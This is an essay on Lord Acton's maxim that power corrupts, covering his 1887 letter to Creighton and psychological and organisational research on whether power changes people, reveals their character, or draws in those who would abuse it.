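# Does Power Corrupt? Concentrated Power in Large Organisations and the Case for Dividing It

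## What Acton claimed, and what the claim could mean

The English historian and Liberal politician Lord Acton (1834–1902) wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" in a private letter in April 1887. It has since become probably the best-known sentence in English about power. People quote it against kings, party bosses and chief executives, and lately against the few firms that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Psychologists have tried to test it in laboratories, and economists and political scientists have tried to test it using the records of companies and parliaments. People who quote it usually mean that power makes those who hold it worse and that nobody should have too much of it, but Acton was saying neither in quite that form.

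### The quarrel over the popes

Acton was a Catholic who had gone to Rome in 1870 to rally bishops against the doctrine of papal infallibility, and lost. He was writing to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who was professor of ecclesiastical history at Cambridge and the first editor of the *English Historical Review*, which both men had helped to found. Many web pages call Creighton an archbishop. Hanover College's history department, for example, posts the letter as Acton's *Letter to Archbishop Mandell Creighton*. Creighton became a bishop only in 1891 and was never an archbishop. The mistake matters a little because it makes the letter look like a rebuke to a prelate about his own authority, when Acton was criticising a fellow historian's book.

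The book was Creighton's history of the papacy. Its third and fourth volumes, published in 1887, covered 1464 to 1518, including the reign of the Borgia pope Alexander VI. In the preface, which Fish (1947) quotes in *Acton, Creighton, and Lea*, Creighton called the period one of the most ignoble in European history. But he thought it unfair to isolate the popes from their surroundings, and unbecoming to adopt an attitude of "lofty superiority" towards people who had played a prominent part in great affairs. Creighton then had Acton review the volumes for the journal Creighton edited. Acton sent in what he called "the work of an enemy" and toned it down before it was printed. By Fish's account, Creighton was angry at first and later amused.

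Acton and Creighton continued their argument by letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Much of Acton's letter of 5 April concerns the Inquisition. Medieval popes had set up special courts that punished resistance with death, and Sixtus IV had authorised the Spanish tribunal. Acton held that whoever authorises a crime shares the guilt of whoever commits it. The two men also disagreed more broadly about whether historians should judge popes and kings more leniently than other people. Acton took Creighton to be asking historians to presume that such men did no wrong. He replied that any presumption should run against the holders of power, "increasing as the power increases". The famous sentence comes almost immediately afterwards. Acton then argued that since everyone would hang Ravaillac, the obscure man who stabbed Henry IV of France in 1610, historians should not spare Elizabeth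 I, who was said to have asked a gaoler to murder Mary Queen of Scots, or William III, who was said to have ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan.

A presumption decides a case only when the evidence is missing or ambiguous. Acton's was a presumption of guilt, which grew stronger the more power the person had held. He argued in the same passage that because no court tries a pope or a king, the historian's verdict has to make up for the missing trial. This is an argument about justice, and it would hold even if power had no effect on anybody's character. Altholz (2017), in *Lord Acton's judgment on pope and king*, accordingly reads the maxim as "a canon of historical criticism", a warning to historians against softening their judgments, and notes that people mostly cite it as a condemnation of the absolutist state.

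Acton also believed the maxim as a matter of fact. The historian Perez Zagorin, writing in the Virginia Quarterly Review in 1998, says that Acton regarded it as a plain conclusion from history. But Acton had not tested it. His letter lists wicked people in authority, from Luther and Calvin to Cromwell and Louis XIV, with no comparison group of people who had no authority. One of the rules of method he sent with the letter is also biased against the powerful, because it makes the final judgment of a person depend on his worst action. A king has the power to order a massacre, so under this rule he will tend to come out worse than a blacksmith of the same character.

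Creighton did not dispute the facts either. In his reply of 9 April he granted that the morality of men in power is "almost always lower" than that of the mass of men, and he described the popes as men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power". He also admitted that he had been too easy on Sixtus IV. But he still disagreed with Acton about blame. He thought that a man who does wrong for an institution is not quite the same as a man who does it for himself, and he looked on the statesmen of the past with pity.

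A generation later, Butterfield (1931) criticised the maxim, starting from this same gap between explaining and blaming. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, an attack on historians who judge the past by present standards, he granted that Acton "may have been stating the wisest of truths" but objected to how Acton used it. If power corrupts whoever holds it, then some of a pope's crimes are due to his position, and the maxim could excuse him as easily as condemn him. Acton used it only to condemn, as the reason for making no allowance at all. Butterfield's example was Napoleon, whom no government, police or fear of disapproval held back. He wrote that we do not know whether the king of Prussia, or we ourselves, would have been more moderate with the same freedom.

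This seems right as an objection to Acton's verdicts on individuals, and Acton may have come to accept something like it. Fish cites a recollection by Acton's son that his father, near death, urged him to make allowance for human weakness. The objection is much weaker against the presumption as a precaution. A bank that has two people count the till is accusing neither of them, and it needs no theory of blame to justify the rule.

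The maxim soon became separated from the argument around it, and most people now know only that one sentence. Extracts from the letter appeared in 1904 and 1907, but the notes to *The Correspondence between Lord Acton and Bishop Creighton* (1940) describe them as inadequate. The idea was older than the letter. According to WIST's quotations page *Pitt, William the Elder*, the former prime minister told the House of Lords on 9 January 1770, during the dispute over the radical politician John Wilkes, that "Unlimited power is apt to corrupt the minds of those who possess it." Pitt's version covers only unlimited power, but because it refers to the mind, it is closer than Acton's to a claim that a psychologist could test.

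### Narrower words

Any such test needs narrower terms than Acton used. *Power* inside an organisation is unequal control over things that other people need or want. A warehouse supervisor who draws up the shifts has power over the packers because they need the hours and she can do without any one of them more easily than they can do without her. *Discretion* is the range of options a person can choose among without anyone's consent. If the supervisor can hand out the Christmas shifts as she pleases but has to ask head office about overtime, she has plenty of discretion over the shifts and hardly any over the overtime, although the packers may have to go through her for both.

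On the modern definition, *corruption* is the use of entrusted power for private gain, against norms that others expect the holder to keep. A purchasing officer who steers a contract to his brother-in-law's firm is corrupt, but one who picks a bad supplier by mistake is not. Acton had something much broader in mind. The popes he condemned had persecuted heretics for the sake of the Church, and Creighton's defence was that they had not done it for themselves, so the worst acts in the letter hardly count as corruption by this definition. Cruelty, recklessness and persecution are other kinds of misconduct, and a study of bribery cannot settle how power affects them.

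Power is also easy to confuse with *status*, which is the respect a person gets from others. A veteran engineer whom everybody consults before touching a machine has status, but may have no say over anyone's pay or leave. The clerk who decides which claims to pay this month may have power but little status.

*Concentration of power* describes an organisation rather than a person. Power is concentrated when few people can decide for many and few others can stop them. One example is a company of two thousand employees whose founder runs it, owns most of the voting shares and picks the directors who could dismiss him. Power is less concentrated in a rival company of the same size whose board can overrule or dismiss its head, even if she gives as many orders as the founder.

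### Why the powerful might behave badly

Acton's sentence, read as a statement of fact, could mean that power changes people. Someone who would otherwise have gone on behaving decently gets power and starts to think and act differently because of it. Researchers call that change the effect of holding power.

The claim could also mean that power goes to the wrong people. Those who want power most, or are best at winning it, may already be greedier or more ruthless than others. On this account, called selection, holding office does not change them.

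Or power may give anyone the chance to misbehave. The holder is the same person as before and no worse than other people, but now has discretion and very little accountability (the prospect of being caught and facing consequences).

The letter contains traces of all of these. Acton writes of "corruption by authority", which sounds like a change in the person. He also says that great men are almost always bad even when they have influence and no authority, which suggests that they were bad before they held office (unless influence also corrupts). The "want of legal responsibility" is a point about accountability, as is Butterfield's Napoleon. Acton did not need to choose among these explanations, since any of them would support a presumption against the powerful. Anyone trying to reduce misconduct does have to choose, or at least guess how much each contributes. Shorter terms of office make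 sense if power slowly changes people, but better vetting is the obvious answer to selection, and audits to missing accountability.

Ordinary evidence is rarely enough to tell them apart. Suppose a publishing firm promotes an editor called Helen to head of her department. Her expense claims were accurate throughout her nine years as an editor. Eighteen months after the promotion, the finance office notices that she has been charging the firm for family dinners and rounding up her taxi fares.

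Perhaps the job changed Helen, and she came to feel that the rules were for other people. Perhaps she was always like this, in a firm that promotes those who push hardest for themselves, and kept her expense claims honest only while she wanted the promotion. Or perhaps she is ordinary, and most of her colleagues would have done the same in her position. Editors hand their receipts to a manager who reads them, but heads of department approve their own.

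Her clean record does not settle it, because as an editor she had a manager checking her and a reason to look honest. Even if the firm checked everybody's claims and found that 15% of heads and 5% of editors had padded theirs, that would not settle it either, because each of the explanations predicts a gap like that.

A lottery would help. *Random assignment* means giving a role by lot, so that differences in behaviour cannot come from who was chosen. Suppose eighty editors are willing to run a department, and the firm fills its forty posts by drawing names from a hat. Greedy and scrupulous editors will be split roughly equally between the two groups, because the draw does not depend on character. (Chance will leave some imbalance, which tends to shrink as the groups grow.) If the forty new heads then pad their expenses clearly more than the forty who stayed editors, the firm cannot attribute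 the difference to the kind of person who becomes a head.

That still leaves two explanations, since a new head gains power and freedom from checks at the same time. So the firm has to hold a second lottery to decide who is audited. Half the heads and half the editors must send every receipt to an auditor, and the firm pays the others whatever they claim. If heads pad their claims no more than editors who face the same checks, and the unaudited pad more than the audited in both jobs, then opportunity explains the misconduct. If heads pad more than editors under the same checks, something about holding the post has changed how they behave. To see whether selection adds anything, the firm can compare its lottery heads with heads who won their posts in the usual competition, again under the same checks. The answer could easily be a mixture. If heads pad more than editors only when nobody checks,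 power and the lack of accountability are working together.

Even this design has limits. A headship brings higher pay and more respect along with control over other people, so the lottery measures their combined effect unless the firm holds pay and status constant. It also can't show how power would affect editors who would never have entered. And no real firm hands out departments this way. Psychologists have run similar experiments with small amounts of real power, and researchers who study politicians have used elections decided by a handful of votes as the closest substitute.

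### Whether to divide authority

Even if all of that research found that power changes nobody, it would still make sense to ask whether one person should hold so much of it, because that question is about how the organisation is arranged. Helen's firm could reasonably want a second signature on every head's expenses because some heads are dishonest when they arrive, because ordinary people will be tempted to cheat if nobody reads their claims, or merely because honest heads mistype figures. A *check* is any arrangement that lets someone else see, block, punish or undo a power-holder's decision, and its designer does not need to know which of these problems the firm has.

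In his letter, Acton's remedy for misused power is the judgement of historians, which comes after popes and kings are dead. His politics went further. Zagorin summarises his view of liberty as including limits on the state's authority, which the law and independent bodies such as churches would impose while rulers were still in power.

The inference can fail in the other direction too. Power may well make people worse, but it may still be wise to leave certain decisions to one person if waiting for several people to agree would do more harm than the misconduct it prevents. A town can know that its fire chief has grown overbearing in the post and still want a single person to order an evacuation.

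## The view that power changes the person who holds it

People who hold this view think the same person will on average behave worse with power than without it, because power changes what she notices, how she feels and what she believes she is owed. They need not think that power corrupts everyone. The American psychologist David Kipnis ran the classic early experiment on the question in 1972 and titled his paper "Does Power Corrupt?"

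### Kipnis's supervisors

Kipnis gave 28 business students the same task of supervising workers in a simulated company and keeping them producing. He told half of the students that they held the powers of a real manager, such as raising a worker's pay or transferring him. The other half had no such powers and could only persuade their workers. According to MacLellan's undergraduate thesis, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), the supervisors with powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 of those attempts (16%). The supervisors without powers relied on it every time.

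That last result is no surprise, since they had nothing else to use. The 16% is more interesting because these supervisors could have explained, encouraged or appealed to a worker's pride, but five times out of six they used their official powers instead.

Kipnis then asked the students about the workers. Those with powers rated the workers' ability and value to the company lower. Those without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to his own motivation, while those with powers tended to credit something external, such as pay. Of the supervisors without powers, 79% were interested in meeting the worker over a coffee or a Coke, compared with 35% of those with powers. With fourteen people in each group, that is about eleven against five. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in twenty, so the coffee result is weak evidence by itself.

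Kipnis later built these findings into a theory of what he called the "metamorphic effects" of power. Festa's doctoral dissertation, *Leadership Style and Leader Perceptions of Subordinate Attributes*, summarises its core claim that successfully controlling someone has unintended effects on the person in control. Suppose a supervisor threatens to dock a worker's pay because that is quicker than arguing, and he does the job. He might have done it anyway, but she has no way of knowing, and the obvious explanation is that her threat worked. She therefore takes the credit for his output and begins to see him as somebody who works only under pressure. That lowers her opinion of him and makes her quicker to threaten next time. On this account, obedience makes things worse, since a worker who always complies never gives his boss any reason to think he has a will of his own.

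One of Kipnis's results fits the theory well. The more often a supervisor with powers had tried to influence the workers, the lower she rated them. But the causation could run the other way, because a supervisor who already thinks badly of a worker has more reason to keep trying to influence him.

The experiment's great strength is that Kipnis handed out the powers himself, so the students who got them had not schemed or competed for them. But it is a weak test of Acton's claim because nobody in it did anything wrong. The students used powers that the experimenter had told them they could use, and having a low opinion of a worker is not misconduct. At most, Kipnis showed an early step towards misconduct, in which people with power over others came to see them as less capable and less worth knowing.

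MacLellan could find no published replication by 2013, even after asking a group of specialists, so he tried a small one himself. Seven students sent emails to two imaginary workers who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles. He counted only threats as uses of a manager's powers, found two in 28 attempts at influence, and suggested that management norms had softened since 1972. But every student with powers had offered a two-dollar raise, which is the kind of power that Kipnis's supervisors used. Three of the seven also openly doubted that the workers existed. The pilot is therefore weak evidence for or against Kipnis's findings.

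### Rewards without threats

Kipnis's explanation applies only when the person with power has someone to give orders to. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) proposed a more general explanation in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, and it became the leading theory of power in social psychology. They define power as a relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them.

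The argument begins with the surroundings of powerful people, who have more money, praise and help within reach than others do, and fewer people who can interfere with them. People without power live with more threats and have to worry about what their superiors will do. Keltner and his co-authors then draw on the psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who had argued that separate motivational systems handle these two kinds of situation. The approach system responds to rewards and moves a person towards them. The inhibition system interrupts whatever the person is doing and makes her look for danger. On this theory, power activates the approach system and lack of power activates the inhibition system.

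According to the theory, people who get power would pay more attention to what they could gain and less to what could go wrong. Their mood would improve. They would judge quickly and by rules of thumb, where a subordinate would think a decision through, and they would act on impulses they once held back. For example, they would more readily take second helpings, eat messily, tease and interrupt. The theory's last proposition is that power makes socially inappropriate behaviour more likely.

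Helen, the editor who began charging family dinners to her firm after her promotion, would be a textbook case. When she was an editor, the thought of the manager who read her receipts stopped her. Now that she is head of department, she thinks about the dinner, and the manager comes to mind less often and with less force. This could happen without her becoming greedier or working out that she would get away with it.

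Some of the theory's evidence is less direct. Keltner and his co-authors cite a study of US Supreme Court opinions, which found that justices writing for a minority reasoned in more complex ways than those writing for a unanimous court. They take this as a sign that people with less power think more carefully, but unanimous cases may simply be easier.

Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, accepts that power moves people to act but doubts that they mainly seek pleasure. She calls the evidence on mood mixed, although a newer meta-analysis of more than 400 studies, described in *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), found that power's emotional effects were stronger than its cognitive ones. One of Guinote's reasons is research on monkeys, which had similar levels of dopamine, a brain chemical that drives the pursuit of goals, when they were housed alone.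 Once they lived in groups and had formed a hierarchy, the dominant animals had more dopamine, but the subordinates took more cocaine when researchers made it available. This fits badly with the idea that high rank makes animals hungry for rewards.

In Guinote's version, power strengthens whatever goal is foremost in the holder's mind, and for people in organisations this is often the organisation's goal. In a survey she cites, business managers in 15 countries consistently put the growth of the business first. This version fits Acton's popes better than the original, which is about self-indulgence and has trouble explaining an inquisitor. If power makes people pursue an institution's aims with fewer doubts, some of the worst conduct may come from people who take nothing for themselves.

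### Distance from other people

In *The social distance theory of power*, Joe Magee and Pamela Smith start from the relationship between people rather than from the rewards available to the power holder. They define power as unequal dependence, like that of warehouse packers on the supervisor who draws up their shifts. They infer that the supervisor will feel more distant from the packers than they feel from her, because they have to keep her in mind and she can forget about them. People who feel distant from others should be harder to influence and should put less effort into working out what others think and feel. Distance should also make their thinking more abstract, so that a supervisor thinks about staffing levels while a packer thinks about missing his daughter's birthday.

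The idea that people pay attention to those they depend on is older. Guinote and Chen (2018), in *Power as Active Self*, trace it to the psychologist Susan Fiske, who argued in 1993 that people study those who control what happens to them. The same pattern appears in other primates. In one experiment, male rhesus monkeys gave up a drink for the chance to look at the faces of high-ranking monkeys. In another study, hotel managers spent less time than their subordinates reading about simulated job candidates' personal qualities, as opposed to details that matched an ethnic stereotype.

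This would explain how a decent person could come to do harm without becoming greedier or more malicious. A manager who cancels leave at short notice might care about the distress this causes, but never find out about it because she has no need to ask.

The inattention has limits, however. MacLellan describes an experiment in which participants exchanged emails about a meeting, each playing either a professor or a student, and the professors remembered more of the details. The powerful also pay attention to people who are useful to them, which makes the theory more precise. Live Science's *Power Leads to Illusions of Closeness* reports a contrary result from a study presented at a psychology conference. People who felt powerful also felt closer to others, and more similar to whoever was judging them. This result is compatible with the evidence of inattention if the powerful feel close to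 people without knowing them well, and Guinote and Chen do cite evidence that power-holders overestimate how much others like and agree with them. In that case, however, the ignorance is not caused by the felt distance at the centre of Magee and Smith's theory.

Magee and Smith criticise the approach-inhibition theory for what it cannot predict and for the lack of direct evidence for its mechanism. The disagreement matters in practice because regular contact with the people a decision affects should help if the problem is social distance, but may do little if the problem is an overactive pull towards rewards.

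### What organisations add

Laboratory participants usually hold power over strangers for an hour or so, whereas the head of a company may hold it for fifteen years over people whose jobs depend on her opinion of them. The case that power changes people over time therefore rests heavily on what happens around the holder inside an organisation.

Flattery is the most familiar mechanism. Subordinates have every reason to praise a boss and little reason to criticise her, so their praise reflects her position more than her work. If she believes it, she will overrate herself more with each year in office. But powerful people may not believe it. Smith, the co-author of the social distance theory, lists a 2018 article with Kunstman and Fitzpatrick (Smith, in *Publications*) whose title reports that the powerful discount subordinates' praise and, as a result, think less of the person giving it. London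 Business School likewise describes people in power becoming cynical about their colleagues' motives. So flattery could corrupt a boss who believes it, but it could also corrupt one who sees through it, if she concludes that nobody around her is sincere and stops listening. Both are plausible, but a view that counts both outcomes as support risks explaining too much. Its proponents need to specify in advance which bosses will respond in which way.

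Filtered information is a stronger mechanism because it does not depend on the boss being vain. A warehouse manager hears that the new system is "mostly working" from a team leader who heard that it fails every Tuesday. Each person has softened the news a little before passing it up, without lying outright. The manager's own behaviour makes this worse. Guinote cites studies in which powerful people speak first, speak more, interrupt more and take less advice. *Identifying and mitigating the negative effects of power in organizations* adds that managers tend to overestimate how good their relations with subordinates are, so they may not suspect that anyone is holding back. After some years of this, a manager can do serious damage while believing that all is well.

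Sturm and Antonakis (2014) write in *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field, that having power usually brings on entitlement, the sense that one deserves special treatment, though they warn that the consequences of power are not always bad. Entitlement is a better candidate than high self-esteem for the link between power and misconduct. Kipnis found no difference in self-esteem between his two groups, and Mead et al. (2018) note that recalling a time of power raised self-esteem in one study, but giving people real control over a group task did not. They therefore looked at entitlement and the readiness to exploit others, which together make up the most socially harmful part of narcissism. Real power increased both, but the increase depended on a person's testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes power as most harmful in the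 hands of those who want it most. This is evidence that power changes some people more than others.

Heads of department do work long hours and carry more responsibility, which can also encourage a sense of entitlement. Guinote notes that people who contribute more to a group may feel deserving and fail to notice that they are being unfair. After a year of late evenings, Helen may regard the family dinners as something the firm owes her.

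Organisations may also weaken a restraint that works in smaller groups. In *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) argue that groups tend to give power to members who serve the group's interests, then keep them in line through reputation and gossip. Keltner later described a "power paradox" in which people rise by being considerate and then, as he told Experience Life's *The Power Paradox*, "stop using the skills that are the foundation of our power". Someone who did this among friends would soon lose influence, but a manager appointed by head office can keep her job for years after her staff stop respecting her.

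### What would count for and against it

The view makes three testable predictions. Misconduct should rise after people gain power, compared with similar people who did not. It should rise further with more power and more time in office. It should also appear in people who were honest before, since the view is that power corrupts honest people too.

The theories do not support all these predictions equally. The approach-inhibition account describes a state that could begin on the first day of a job and fade when the job ends. It does not obviously imply that the tenth year should be worse than the second. The prediction that behaviour worsens over time comes mostly from flattery, filtered information, entitlement and Kipnis's cycle of orders and contempt, all of which build up. If misconduct jumps on appointment and then stays flat, that would favour the approach-inhibition account and count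 against the organisational explanation. If someone goes on bullying colleagues after stepping down, that would support the organisational explanation instead.

Keltner and his co-authors treat the removal of threats as part of how power works, and they say that accountability limits its effects. This is close to the rival explanation that the powerful misbehave simply because nobody can stop them. The audit lottery at Helen's firm would still distinguish the two explanations, because a head whose attention has shifted towards rewards will give too little thought even to an audit they know about.

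It would be hard to maintain that power changes people in the way Acton feared if Helen's firm ran both its lotteries and the new heads padded their expenses no more than the remaining editors, with or without auditors. This would also have to hold for heads with large budgets and for heads in their eighth year, in a sample big enough to reveal a modest difference. A null result from forty students who had power for twenty minutes would not be enough, because, on this view, power may take longer than that to change people. If misconduct rose only among people who had scored high on entitlement beforehand, the view would survive in a reduced form, as a claim about what power does to certain people.

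Lowered restraint need not lead to bad behaviour, however. *From power to action* (Galinsky et al., 2003) found that power makes people readier to act, whatever the action. In one experiment, participants with power were more likely to move an annoying fan. According to Guinote's review, power made people more generous in tasks that invited them to help and more selfish in tasks that offered personal gain. This makes sense if inhibition holds back kindness as well as greed. A junior employee may want to defend a colleague in a meeting but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, while a director has less to fear. Yet Guinote also reports that five-year-olds in a high-ranking position gave fewer stickers to a child in need, including when the experimenters had assigned the rank, so power does not always make people more generous when they are invited to help.

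An experiment that only lets people take tends to make power look corrupting, and one that only lets them give may make power seem to improve people. Experiments in which people with real power divide real money are more informative, as long as participants can be generous as easily as they can be greedy.

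## The view that power reveals character and attracts the wrong people

Whether power makes people generous or selfish may depend on the person as well as the task. On the view that power reveals character, most people hold back because they need other people's goodwill. Powerful people need it less, so they act more on the inclinations they already had. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* quotes a favourite maxim of people who hold this view, that the way to test a man's character is to give him power, and credits it to Abraham Lincoln. It seems to come from a speech about Lincoln by the orator Robert Ingersoll.

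People who believe that power reveals character often add the selection argument, that those who would abuse power want it more than others do and win it more often. Either claim could be true without the other. If both are true, the result is worse, because people with the worst inclinations would be more likely to gain the freedom to act on them.

### Character under power

People with what psychologists call a communal orientation help a friend because the friend needs it, while people with an exchange orientation keep rough accounts and expect a favour to come back. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, predicted that power would bring responsibilities to mind for communal people and self-interest for exchange-minded people. They tested this in three studies that cued power without drawing attention to it. In one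 they used words associated with power. In the others they seated some students in a professor's chair behind the desk and others in the visitor's chair. The students in one of these studies then chose which exercises to do themselves and which to leave for another participant. Across the studies, communal people who had received the cues to power behaved more responsibly towards others, and exchange-minded people looked after themselves.

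The indirect method is a strength because students who do not know that a study is about power cannot act out their idea of a powerful person. However, sitting in a professor's chair is very different from being a professor.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, measured something closer to character. They asked 102 undergraduates and 173 working adults how much being caring, fair, generous and so on mattered to their sense of themselves. A high score meant a strong "moral identity". Some of the undergraduates then wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Next they played a game in which each person could take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. The more points a student took, the better her chance of winning a $100 lottery. But if the group took too many, the pool would run dry and nobody would win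 anything, and the students did not know the limit.

Smithsonian Magazine reports that students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Of those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one about 5.5. If the sample had similar numbers of each, a researcher who had not measured moral identity would have seen an average of about 6.5 in both conditions and concluded that power had no effect.

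The survey of working adults gave a similar result. Adults who felt more powerful reported more self-interested conduct, such as cheating an employer, if their moral identity was weak, and less if it was strong. This is weaker evidence than the game, because nobody assigned the sense of power and the adults reported their own conduct. The game is also limited, because the students only remembered having power, and this made a difference of about one point in ten.

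DeCelles and her colleagues explain the split by moral awareness, meaning how readily a person notices that a choice raises a moral question. Feeling powerful increased this awareness in people with a strong moral identity and reduced it in others. Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints*, argue more generally that people with power have less need to watch others, so they attend more to their own thoughts, act on their own preferences and are less swayed by what others do.

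In the first of four studies by Pitesa and Thau, 256 students judged an ethical dilemma that had no clear answer. Beforehand, each wrote about having power over someone, being in someone else's power, or a trip to a grocery store. Some also read, falsely, that everybody else had chosen the same option. Pitesa and Thau expected this to have the most influence on students who felt powerless and the least on those who felt powerful. The results of all four studies, including a survey of managers, supported their theory. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes the same pattern in a 2008 experiment unrelated to ethics. Students drew an alien after some had seen an example with wings. Those who had recalled being powerless tended to add wings to their own alien, and those who had recalled having power did not.

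This would matter in a firm like Helen's. A scrupulous new head could refuse to pad expenses in a department where everybody else does. But the firm's code of conduct would have the least effect on the people with the most discretion, unless they already agreed with it.

The theory assumes that powerful people have a preference to follow. Pitesa and Thau acknowledge that in earlier studies, powerful people who had no preference of their own adapted to the situation more than others did. They reply that everybody has preferences about moral questions, and that these arise before any conscious thought. This is plausible for taking cash from a till, but less so for a conflict-of-interest rule that a new director has never had to think about. That director may pick up the habits of the boardroom instead.

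It is also misleading to say that power only reveals character. In the points game, students with a strong moral identity took less after writing about power than similar students did after writing about an ordinary day. The difference was therefore an effect of holding power, or at least of remembering it. Acton also thought that power changes people, but he expected it to make them worse, while DeCelles and her colleagues found that it made some of them better. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues came closer to Acton's expectation, finding that leaders with power over more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way.

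Helen's firm could use the lottery for headships to tell these views apart, but only if it had measured how scrupulous the editors were before drawing the names. If power makes people worse in general, scrupulous editors who become heads should pad their expenses more than those who don't. If power amplifies character, they should pad them by the same amount or less, while unscrupulous heads should pad theirs much more than unscrupulous editors do.

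### How selection fills the top

Suppose that 10% of a population of 10,000 would abuse power if they had it. Of these people, 30% apply for positions of power, compared with 10% of everyone else. Their applications succeed 25% of the time, compared with 10% for other applicants.

| | Would abuse power | Would not | Share who would abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
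| Seek a post | 300 | 900 | 25% |
| Win a post | 75 | 90 | 45% |

Nobody in the bottom row has changed. But someone who compared the 165 post-holders with the population would find potential abusers more than four times as common among the post-holders, and might well conclude that power corrupts.

The share climbs quickly because each advantage multiplies the ratio of would-be abusers to everyone else. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, and multiplying it by 3 and then by 2.5 gives 7.5 to 9. If the post-holders all competed for a higher level and the would-be abusers were again 2.5 times as likely to win, they would fill about 68% of the posts there. A tall hierarchy could therefore have a much higher share of would-be abusers at the top than in the middle, even with a modest bias at each step.

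These numbers are invented, and the strength of the argument depends on how accurate the multipliers are. Some people clearly seek power more than others. Psychologists measure a trait called dominance partly by asking people whether they want control over others, so dominant people seek power almost by definition. That doesn't show they would abuse it, but there is some evidence that they might. Mead and colleagues found that power's effect on entitlement depended on testosterone, a hormone linked to the desire for power. Researchers have also studied directly whether dishonest people are keener to enter public service.

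### Winning by fear and winning by respect

More is known about who gains power. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) distinguish two strategies for gaining rank. *Dominance* means making others afraid through intimidation and coercion. *Prestige* is the influence people give to someone whose skill or knowledge they respect, which turns status into rank. Their examples are Henry Ford II, who humiliated employees and reminded those who contradicted him that "My name is on the building", and the investor Warren Buffett, whom other executives travel to Nebraska to consult. Ford is an awkward example because he was the founder's grandson, so it is hard to say how much his temper contributed to his rise.

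The experiment by Cheng and her colleagues is better evidence. They put strangers into groups, gave them a task, and had them rate one another afterwards. Dominant and prestigious members both had more influence, whether it was rated by the group, rated by outside observers or measured by how far each person swayed the others. Group members liked the prestigious people but did not much like the dominant ones, who gained influence anyway. When other participants watched clips of the groups while wearing or facing an eye tracker, they looked longer at both kinds of people. According to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a recent review, dominance and prestige also bring influence in small traditional communities around the world.

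These findings are about influence among strangers, which differs from a formal post because a committee that appoints a manager can turn down someone it dislikes. *Rebels with a cause?* reports that people are generally reluctant to give influence to dominant people, but favour them more as leaders when the economy is uncertain or their group is competing with another. Organisations in trouble may therefore be the most likely to appoint a bully.

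Choosing leaders by respect would probably help, but less than it seems. Cheng and her colleagues cite earlier work in which dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated, and they stress that one person can use both, like a teacher whom some pupils fear and others admire. If the two are independent, intimidating people would be about as common among leaders chosen by respect alone as they are in the population.

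Respect can also go to the wrong person. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found that neither prestige nor dominance was related to how much people knew about the task in front of them. Respected people do not always use their standing well. *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes the "Big Men" of Melanesia, who attract followers through skill and wealth, organise them to produce a surplus and share it out. But sometimes such a leader becomes self-aggrandising and uses his prestige to exploit the people who gave it to him.

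The evidence on dominance is also hard to interpret because, according to *Whither dominance?*, many questionnaires labelled "dominance", "leadership" and "assertiveness" measure the same thing. A finding that dominant people become leaders may therefore partly reflect the fact that people who like to lead do so. The selection argument needs to be about people who abuse subordinates, and such abuse is very different from speaking up in meetings.

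Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing that in *People with disagreeable personalities*, and their result is the most serious evidence against the argument. They contacted people in their late thirties who had completed personality questionnaires as students at American universities about 14 years earlier. In two samples, of 457 and 214 people, those who were disagreeable, meaning selfish, combative and manipulative, had gained no more power at work than agreeable people. Extraverts had gained more in both samples. In the smaller sample, colleagues also rated the participants' power, so the result does not depend on people's opinions of themselves.

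The colleagues' ratings also suggest why disagreeable people had about as much power as others. People who intimidated others tended to have more power, as the dominance research would predict, but so did people who cared about others. Disagreeable people intimidated others more and cared about them less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The study followed the students whether or not they wanted power, so it measures the combined effect of seeking power and winning it. If disagreeableness perfectly identified people who would abuse power, potential abusers would make up close to the original 10% of those at the top, far below 45%. Anderson and his colleagues suggest that nasty behaviour among the powerful may instead be a product of their position, which would support the view that power changes people. But the participants were mid-career graduates of selective universities, few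 of whom can have been running large companies, and the study does not show whether disagreeable people are better at keeping power once they have it. The result also means that employers promote selfish and manipulative people as readily as decent ones.

### Choosing better people

If character matters this much, the obvious remedy is to screen candidates for it. *Why employees do bad things* presents a short questionnaire on moral disengagement, the habit of talking oneself out of feeling guilty. Scores on it predicted a decision to commit fraud, a self-serving decision at work, and misconduct reported by employees themselves, their co-workers and their supervisors. That is a good record for a questionnaire, but it is harder to predict how people will behave in a post they have never held.

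Anderson's study gives a sense of how much harder. Disagreeableness at university correlated with aggressive behaviour at work 14 years later at 0.22, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Roughly, if an employer had split the students into a more and a less disagreeable half, 57% of the first group and 43% of the second would have ended up in the more aggressive half at work. Suppose a firm's test is about that good, rejecting 57% of would-be abusers and 43% of everyone else. Applied to the 1,200 applicants in the example, it would cut the share of abusers among the winners from 45% to about 39%, but the firm would have to turn away 558 people, 387 of whom would have done nothing wrong.

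A test taken close to the appointment might do better than one taken 14 years earlier. But those students had no reason to lie, whereas a candidate for a directorship who has to rate the importance of being "fair" and "generous" can see which answer the firm wants. And in one experimental game that gave people real power, scoring as honest beforehand did not protect them from being corrupted by it.

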